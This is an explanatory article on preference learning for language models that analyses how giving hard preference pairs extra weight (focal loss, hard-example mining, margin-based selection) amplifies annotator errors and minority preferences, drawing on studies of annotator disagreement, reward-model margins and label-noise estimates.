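# When giving hard preference pairs more weight amplifies annotator error and disagreement

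## What makes a preference pair hard, and how does training give it more weight?

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining on large amounts of text and, usually, fine-tuning on example answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as mostly a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred.

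A model learns little from many preference pairs because it already ranks the two responses as the annotator did. A pair is hard, roughly, when the model ranks the responses the opposite way or can barely separate them. Many training methods give hard pairs more weight, on the reasoning that a model has most to learn from its mistakes. This assumes that the label is reliable. If the annotator made an error, or if careful annotators would disagree about the pair, the extra weight trains the model more strongly on that error or on one side of the disagreement.

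### Collecting the pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which a fine-tuned model produces two responses to each prompt and human labellers say which they prefer. Real projects are more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 pairs. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, 17 different models generated the responses, and three to five people judged each pair. Annotators rated their preference on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified it in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use a language model.

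To clean the data, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements for each pair and averaged them. They discarded a pair if even those three differed by more than two points, because this probably meant that the task was too subjective or that the annotators had missed something important. They kept pairs that averaged to a tie in the published data but did not train reward models on them.

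The annotator can also be a model. In UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset used in many experiments in this field, GPT-4 rated the responses, and the higher-rated response in each pair became the preferred one. This is cheap, but Wang and colleagues point out that the annotating model's accuracy limits the quality of the data, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses. Lambert reports that academic work finds model-made preference data performs about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

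### From a label to a loss

To learn from labels, training needs a rule connecting them to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring response is preferred with probability 0.88. If they differ by 0.5, that probability is only 0.62, so 38 labels in 100 should go to the lower-scoring response. Under the model, some labels will therefore be inconsistent, mostly on pairs with close scores. But the model uses the same scores for every annotator, so it cannot represent two people who consistently want different things.

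A reward model is a model that produces such scores, commonly a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

The difference inside the brackets is the model margin, m. It is positive when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, and negative when it reverses them.

In the older recipe, a second stage of reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses without drifting far from a reference model, usually its own starting point. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known form of the best possible model for that second stage and solved it for the reward:

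r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores:

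loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. If the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is zero at the first step, and all pairs begin equally hard.

### The ordinary loss already weights by error

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

−β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

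The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The factor σ(−m) in front sets the pair's weight. It equals 1 − p, where p = σ(m) is the probability the model assigns to the label. At a margin of +2 the factor is 0.12, and at −2 it is 0.88, about seven times as much. The same factor appears in the gradient of the reward-model loss. The table lists it for a range of margins, along with the corresponding figure for the focal loss, which emphasizes hard pairs more strongly and is described later.

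| Model margin m | Probability p of the label | Loss −log p | Gradient factor, ordinary loss | Gradient factor, focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| +4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

The ordinary factor never exceeds 1, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong pulls at most twice as hard as one on which it is undecided. The large ratios arise because the factor shrinks on pairs that the model has already learned. The update also depends on the bracket, which differs in size from pair to pair. The weighting still matters, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the language model could degenerate. Anyone who trains with this loss is therefore weighting pairs by error, even if they don't intend to.

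### Five measures of hardness

Studies of hard pairs do not all mean the same pairs. Five measures are in common use.

- Training loss is the loss on a pair that the model is training on. Under the ordinary loss it is just the current model margin in another form.
- Held-out loss comes from a model that has not seen the pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split their data in half, trained a model on each half and scored the other half with it. They did this three times and averaged the results.
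- The learned step is the point in training after which the margin stays above a threshold, 0.4 in the work of Gao and colleagues, who computed it on held-out pairs only. It tracks held-out loss closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of four models.
- The model margin can count with or without its sign. Without the sign, a pair at −5 looks easy, because the model separates the responses clearly. With the sign, it is among the hardest in the dataset.
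- The rating gap is the difference between the ratings that annotators or a judge model gave the two responses. It needs no extra computation. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use it, and find a gap below 1.0 in about half the pairs of both UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset from the company Argilla.

An invented pair shows how far these can diverge. The prompt asks how many days February 1900 had. One response says 28, which is right, since a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The other says 29 and explains, fluently, that 1900 is divisible by four. A judge model rates them 9 and 3, so by rating gap the pair is very easy. A small model that has not trained on it falls for the explanation and has a margin of −1.5. That is a held-out loss of 1.70, and the margin never reaches 0.4 during the run, so by held-out loss and learned step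 the pair is very hard. Now put it in the training set and go over the data several times. The model memorises the answer, the margin climbs to +2, and the training loss drops to 0.13. By that measure the pair has become easy, although the model may be no better at leap years. (Memorisation of this sort is one reason why, as Lambert notes, reward models usually train on each pair only once.)

Real datasets show the same split. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared margins on UltraFeedback from DPO-trained models with those from an external reward model and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs that the DPO-trained model confidently ranked as labeled had strongly negative margins under the external model. But margins from two DPO-trained models of different sizes agreed closely. A finding about pairs with small rating gaps may therefore not hold for pairs with high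 loss.

### Deliberate emphasis

Several techniques upweight pairs beyond the weighting built into the loss. Upweighting a pair means making it count for more through the loss, sampling or the choice of data.

- Focal loss: multiply the loss on each pair by (1 − p)^γ, with γ above zero.
- Hard-example mining: compute the loss on a batch of examples, then update only on the k examples where it is highest.
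- Resampling of past mistakes: draw a pair more often once the model has misranked it, for instance in proportion to 1 + c × (number of mistakes so far).
- Selection by margin: keep only pairs with m ≤ τ, for some cut-off τ.
- Querying close pairs: from a pool of unlabelled pairs, send annotators those with the smallest |r_A − r_B|.

The first two became popular in computer vision for a reason that had little to do with label quality. An object detector may check 100,000 candidate locations in a picture, nearly all of them empty background. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to keep these easy cases from outweighing the rest. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best for them, focal loss divides the loss by 100 for an example at p = 0.9, but by at most four for a misclassified example. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based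 Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, were addressing the same surplus of easy examples.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that focal loss does the opposite of robust losses, which limit the effect of outliers by shrinking the influence of examples with large errors. With γ = 2, a preference pair at a margin of −2 has a gradient about 220 times as large as one at +2, compared with seven times under the ordinary loss. Some recent methods give hard pairs less weight instead. For example, FocalPO (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor p^γ to shrink the influence of misranked pairs, and Selective DPO (Gao and colleagues) drops the pairs with the highest held-out loss.

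Resampling resembles AdaBoost, an older algorithm that raises the weight of misclassified examples after every round. Selection by margin is newer. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep roughly the tenth of a dataset with the smallest margins, as measured by a model that has already been through preference training and is usually not the one they then train. They argue that the gradient factor peaks at a margin of zero, where the model is least certain, but this is true only if no margin is negative, because the factor keeps rising below zero, as the table shows. Their ranking uses the signed margin, so the first pairs they pick are those where the selecting model's implicit rewards disagree most with the label.

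Querying differs from the rest because it happens before any label exists. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) uses the predicted margin as a proxy for the model's uncertainty when choosing which pairs to annotate. Uncertainty can come from the model's ignorance of what people want, which more labels can reduce, or from randomness in people's answers, which more labels cannot remove. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one common criterion, the average entropy of the predicted answer, measures the randomness. It selects the pairs whose labels will be closest to a coin toss and which people find hardest to judge.

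### Three things a hard pair can be

A pair may be hard because its label is wrong, in the sense that the annotator would withdraw it on careful review. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The prompt supplied a passage, asked what Zulu soldiers were called, and required the reply "No answer" if the passage did not contain the answer, which it did not. The reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above "No answer", so the incorrect answer went into the dataset as the preferred response. The language model correctly favoured "No answer", which gave the labelled preference a margin of −5.5. Huang and colleagues had considered ranking pairs by the reward model's margin minus the language model's. This pair scored 11.7 on that measure, nearly seven times the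 average, so it would have counted as unusually valuable training data despite its wrong label, whereas the rating gap alone would have made it look easy.

A pair may instead be contested, meaning that careful annotators disagree about it because their tastes, values or readings of the prompt differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who prefers the short response has not made a mistake and would not change their mind on a second look.

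Annotators also disagree on some pairs because their values differ. In another prompt that Zhang and colleagues quote, a user asks what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response is a refusal, and the other is enthusiastic help. Which is better depends on what the annotator thinks a model should help with, and a single label records only one view.

Or the pair may be difficult but correctly labeled, like the one about February 1900. The model has not yet learned to rank the two responses, and these are the pairs that advocates of upweighting want to give more weight. But the factor depends only on the margin, so at a margin of −2 a pair gets a factor of 0.88 whether its label is wrong, disputed, or correct but not yet learned.

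## Are hard pairs wrongly labelled, contested or only difficult?

Nobody has yet sorted a large set of hard preference pairs into those that are wrongly labelled, those that are contested, and those that are difficult but correctly labelled. Some researchers collect several labels for each pair and conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from taste or interpretation. Others train reward models, look at the labels that differ from the models' predictions, and conclude that many labels are wrong. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies measure different things.

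### How often annotators agree

Two people who judge the same pair often choose different responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons and that OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. Language models acting as annotators agreed with one another on more than 90%.

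It is tempting to read 72.6% agreement as a noise rate of 27.4%, but this is a mistake even if every disagreement comes from an error. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently misses it with probability e. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 27.4% then gives e = 0.16. Agreement of 63% gives about 0.25, and agreement of 80% gives 0.11. This calculation misses errors that annotators share, because two people who both believe a fluent but wrong answer will agree.

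The same 27.4% could also arise without any errors, if 84% of people sincerely preferred one response and 16% the other on every pair. An agreement rate therefore cannot distinguish wrong labels from contested pairs. Individual annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in one dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

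### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues, whose necklace and video-game examples appeared above, read the disputed pairs to see what annotators disagreed about. They used two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or declaring a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

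A pair counts as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

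To build a list of causes, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement among themselves (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The ten causes and their frequencies among diverging pairs were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
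| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. They also conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements better than annotator error does.

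The last row counts pairs in which a response contains an error, such as a made-up fact or garbled output, not pairs with an error in the label. One annotator may have missed a false statement, which makes the label wrong in the sense used here, while another may have noticed it and thought it minor, which makes the pair contested. The 14% and 24% therefore include both wrongly labelled and contested pairs.

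Careless errors are even harder to find this way, because the list has no category for them and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. If one response is long and the other short, a reader can attribute the disagreement to verbosity even when the dissenting annotator wasn't paying attention. The study shows convincingly that most disputed pairs offer something reasonable to disagree about, but it gives only a rough idea of how many labels are mistakes.

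The share of value-laden pairs depends heavily on the prompts. The four refusal categories add up to 45% in MultiPref, before allowing for overlap, and to 8% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection designed to test harmlessness, such as one asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. In a dataset without such prompts, contested pairs will mostly be about length and layout.

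### Reward models take sides on contested pairs

A reward model could respond to a contested pair by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's label separately. Some were Bradley-Terry models, and others were regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), on MultiPref.

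For each model they measured how strongly it favoured the response it scored higher. For Bradley-Terry models this is a probability between 0.5 and 1. For Nemotron and the regression models it is a difference in scores, so those rows use different scales. On pairs where annotators agreed, the averages were:

| Reward model | Test data | Training labels | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
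| Skywork | MultiPref | public model | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bradley-Terry | MultiPref | majority | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley-Terry | MultiPref | all | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry | HelpSteer2 | majority | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry | HelpSteer2 | all | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | public model | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Regression | HelpSteer2 | majority | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression | HelpSteer2 | all | 0.68 | 0.34 |

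On diverging pairs, the regression model trained with majority labels gave the two responses rewards that differed by 1.22 on average, closer to the 1.57 for agreed preferences than to the 0.86 for ties. The difference rose to 1.34 on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The model therefore still scored one response clearly higher, though by somewhat less than on agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that reward models in general scored diverging pairs much like agreed ones.

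Training on every annotator's label did not solve this, because it made the models less confident on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. For example, the regression model's average difference on agreed preferences fell from 1.57 to 0.68.

Whether a pair counts as hard can depend on who labelled it. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.75 that an annotator will prefer the longer necklace answer. If the label comes from someone who likes detail, the model margin is +1.1, the loss is 0.29 and the gradient factor is 0.25. If it comes from someone who likes brevity, the margin is −1.1, the loss is 1.39 and the gradient factor is 0.75. The prompt and responses are identical in both cases, and neither annotator has made a mistake.

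If people split evenly on pairs like this, about half will enter the dataset as easy and half as hard, so a trainer who examines only high-loss pairs will miss many contested ones. The absolute margin doesn't help either, because it is 1.1 whether the pair enters as easy or hard.

Zhang and colleagues tested that second approach by using a small score difference as a sign that a pair was contested. They measured how well this worked by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen uncontested one. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the smallest differences belong to pairs that annotators agree are ties.

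#### Predicting a spread of opinion

They then built reward models that predict how much annotators will disagree. Their mean-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the rewards for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the expected label is a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and a larger one means a significant preference. The model uses the two distributions to predict the share of annotators who will choose each label, and is trained to bring these shares closer to the observed ones. During training, it also allows the two rewards to be correlated, because an annotator tends to rate similar responses alike.

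To find contested pairs, the team computed

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. A low value means that the average rewards are close compared with the spread of opinion. A second design, available only for HelpSteer2, predicts how annotators will distribute their ratings from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to receive both extremes.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
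|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-distribution model | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |
| New mean-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Earlier mean-variance method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | 0.488 | – | 0.669 |
| Regression, all labels | – | 0.481 | – | 0.675 |

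The best new model on each dataset gains about 0.16 in AUROC over the ordinary reward models, with little or no loss of accuracy. The text of a pair therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree, which a single score discards. But an AUROC of 0.65 is low, so a trainer who used this signal to remove contested pairs would also remove many uncontested ones.

#### Judge models do the same

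Much preference data comes from judge models rather than people, and these models also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a preference, and 42.6% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

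When annotators had disagreed about a harmlessness prompt with one complying response and one refusal, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it favoured those that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that simply stated an inability to comply. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

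The team also used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an underspecified request, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of those.

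A dataset labelled by one such judge may therefore look more consistent than human data even if it contains many contested pairs. The judge repeatedly decides contested pairs in the same direction, and a single label per pair can't show disagreement.

### Evidence that many low-margin labels are wrong

The main evidence for labelling error comes from *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by a group centred on Fudan University. The group also described the same experiments in its *Secrets of RLHF* report. They worked mostly with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair.

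About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, even though the models had trained on those labels. The share was about 15% in a summarization dataset from OpenAI. In one of the negative pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. "That's a tough one" is labelled as better than a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin is −5.86. This label is hard to explain as a matter of taste. In a pair with a margin near zero, the responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?", and a preference either way means little.

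The group tested the labels in three ways.

- They had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, sorted the pairs by margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 95.6% of the highest.
- They split the training data into tenths by margin and trained a separate reward model on each. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models at about chance level. The remaining tenths all helped, although the very highest was not the best.
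- They flipped the labels in each of the lowest two tenths and trained again. The resulting reward models performed about as well as those from normal data.

They also flipped the labels on the lowest tenth of pairs in the full dataset, trained a new reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the resulting language model with one from the standard procedure. On harmful prompts, the new model won 66% of comparisons and lost 10%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 20% and lost 20%.

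These results show that the labels with the most negative margins usually contradict the dominant pattern in the data, but not that annotators would withdraw all of them. Suppose most annotators prefer cautious answers and a minority prefers direct ones. Ten reward models trained on the mixture will learn the majority's preference and give the minority's labels negative margins. A model trained only on those labels will do worse than chance on a validation set that mostly reflects the majority's preference, and flipping the labels will fix this. Wrong labels would produce the same three results. The large gain on harmful prompts, where values differ most, could come from wrong labels or from disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute it to noise in the harmlessness data, and also mention a possible conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

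GPT-4's relabelling is better evidence of error because it does not depend on the majority of annotators, but GPT-4 has its own biases, as the tests of judge models showed. The group found 91% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but only on comparisons between outputs of their trained models. They did not have people relabel the low-margin pairs. The 16.4% agreement is also only for the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, roughly the bottom 3% of a validation set of about 17,000 pairs, which was a tenth of the data. Agreement climbs towards 54% as the margin approaches zero, so GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on nearly half of the pairs with slightly negative margins, and treating the whole negative quarter as mislabelled would overstate the problem considerably.

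Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, flipped labels at random in a summarization dataset and trained Llama-2-7B on it with DPO. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest DPO loss, only about 34% had flipped labels. Some of the other labels in this group may have been wrong in the original dataset, but high DPO loss was clearly a poor guide to which labels the researchers had flipped. An average over ten reward models may be a better guide.

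Automatic error detection gives estimates that vary too widely to show whether hard pairs are wrongly labelled, contested or only difficult. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that uses a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. The setup also treats each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half of a balanced set of labels, so the figure for SHP may reflect a weak classifier as much as bad data.

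Some of the pairs that models get wrong are learnable. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74. When they added each response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best AUROC rose to 0.84. These additions would not make random labelling errors predictable, so at least part of the original difficulty lay with the models. This is only weak evidence that the pairs were difficult but correctly labelled, because the added measurements might also help a model imitate an annotator's habit of choosing longer answers.

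### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on preference learning often state that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. The figure seems to come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024). They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference, and collect rates from earlier papers in a table with three groups.

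| Who supplied the preference | Datasets | Rates listed |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judges | five datasets | 15% to about 41% |
| Reward models | four datasets | 21–37% |

Only the first row is about human labels. It comes from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. In that paper, people agreed with one another on 81% of votes when ties were left out, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%. The corresponding disagreement rates, 19% and 15%, are the lower ends of the first two ranges. By the formula given earlier, 19% disagreement between people would require each person to be wrong only 11% of the time, even if no one differed in taste.

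The reward-model row measures how often a reward model's choice differs from the human label. This rate includes the model's own mistakes. It is also calculated with the human label as the correct answer, which makes it an odd basis for claiming that human labels are noisy. None of the three rows measures how many labels an annotator would withdraw on review.

Later papers dropped these distinctions. Liang and colleagues describe noise as incorrect or ambiguous preferences, and report noise of 20–40% "whether the annotators are humans or LLMs". *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about monitoring and paying human annotators, reports noise above 20% in many datasets. The four works it cites for this figure also supplied the reward-model row.

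Liang and colleagues found that discarding the 20% or 30% of pairs with the highest loss worked better than discarding 10%. They attributed this to a usual noise rate of 20–30%, citing Gao, Alon and Metzler, and recommended a cut-off of 20%. But if much of that noise is disagreement or reward model failure, this cut-off will also remove contested pairs and difficult but correctly labelled ones.

### How far high loss and disagreement overlap

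None of these studies measured how many high-loss pairs annotators disagree on. Measuring this requires several labels per pair and a model's loss on the same pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had margins but only one human label for each pair. Zhang and colleagues had several labels, but they tested whether the unsigned score difference could identify contested pairs and found that it did no better than chance. That result doesn't answer the question, because loss also depends on the sign of the difference.

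Figures for MultiPref give a rough lower bound on the share of negative-margin labels that come from pairs on which annotators disagreed. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels agreed with 66.3% of individual annotators' labels, so the other 33.7% had a negative margin. Each pair has four labels, and when annotators choose different responses, any ranking must contradict at least one of them. Such pairs make up 39% of the dataset, so they account for contradictions on at least 0.39 × ¼, or 9.8%, of all labels. If the test pairs were typical, at least 29% of the negative-margin labels (9.8 out of 33.7) came from pairs with disagreement.

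The true share is probably higher, because many of these pairs will have two or three contradicted labels instead of one. We still could not infer the share of contested pairs from it, since some of the dissenting annotators had made mistakes. We do not have even such a bound for pairs that are difficult but correctly labelled. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations for both datasets, so counting the overlap directly would now require little more than computing a model's loss on each label.

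## Why does weighting by error favour wrong and minority labels?

Weighting by error gives the most weight to pairs on which the model and the label conflict. If such a pair has a right answer, either the model or the label is wrong. Training makes the model's mistakes rarer but leaves the annotators' mistakes in the data, so wrong labels make up a growing share of the conflicts. If annotators disagree about the pair, the model usually learns what most of them prefer, so the labels that conflict with it come from the minority.

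### The share of conflicts that are label errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are wrongly labelled, and a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and makes mistakes independently of the annotators. The model contradicts 80 of the 100 wrong labels, because it ranks those pairs correctly. It also contradicts 180 of the 900 correct labels, so 80 of its 260 conflicts, or 31%, are label errors. A model with 95% accuracy contradicts 95 wrong labels and only 45 correct ones, so 68% of its conflicts are label errors.

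For a noise rate η and a model accuracy a, the share is

ηa / [ηa + (1 − η)(1 − a)]

| Model accuracy | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 80% | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% | 83% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 96% |

Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the annotators, more than half of the pairs where it disagrees with the label are mislabelled. When the model is 50% accurate, these pairs are no more likely to be mislabelled than pairs in the dataset as a whole. Upweighting them is therefore least risky at the start of training and becomes riskier as the model learns.

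In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) added 10% random label errors to three image datasets and trained only on the highest-loss examples in each large batch. The selected examples were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and test accuracy was far lower than with randomly chosen examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested Selective Backprop, a method that is more likely to train on images with higher loss. They set it to use about a third of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten kinds of object. With clean labels, it reached a target error with a third as many training examples as ordinary training, and its best error rate was almost the same (4.4% against 4.3%). With a quarter of the labels randomised, its error was 12.3%, against 8.5% for ordinary training. With half randomised,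 it was 33.7% against 13.3%.

The effect should be weaker in preference data than in image classification. People rarely dispute whether a photograph shows a frog, and image classifiers make few mistakes, so a high loss is strong evidence of a wrong label. Reward models are much less accurate. The MultiPref model described above agreed with 66% of individual labels. If every pair had a clear right answer and 10% of the labels were wrong, the model's accuracy would be about 70%, and label errors would account for about 21% of its disagreements with the labels.

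### How extra weight reverses a majority

Now suppose that nobody has made a mistake. Of 1,000 similar pairs, each with one label, 900 labels favour response A and 100 favour response B. The model learns to prefer A, so the 100 labels for B count as its mistakes. If a trainer multiplies their weight by λ and trains again, the effective share of B is

0.1λ / (0.1λ + 0.9)

At λ = 9 the two responses tie, and at λ = 20 B has 69% of the weight. A smaller λ is enough to reverse the preference when the original split is closer.

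| Weight λ on past mistakes | Share of B, 90/10 split | Share of B, 75/25 split | Share of B, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| 20 | 69% | 87% | 93% |

The tie occurs when λ equals the majority's share divided by the minority's. The same figures apply if everyone prefers A and 10% of the labels are mistakes, because the two datasets look identical.

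All this assumes that the model cannot distinguish the pairs labelled A from those labelled B. Suppose instead that B is the longer answer, and that in the 100 pairs where annotators preferred it, the user had asked for detail. The model can then learn to give long answers to those users and short ones to everybody else. Those 100 pairs are difficult but correctly labelled, and giving them extra weight speeds up this learning without worsening results on the other 900.

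A large model can also separate the two groups by memorising individual pairs. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights clearly affected neural networks early in training, but that after enough passes over the data, even ratios of 256 to 1 usually made no difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this theoretically for networks that can separate their training data. This doesn't make upweighting safe for preference learning, because a network that memorises every pair also memorises the wrong labels, and preference training usually stops after one to three passes, when weights still matter.

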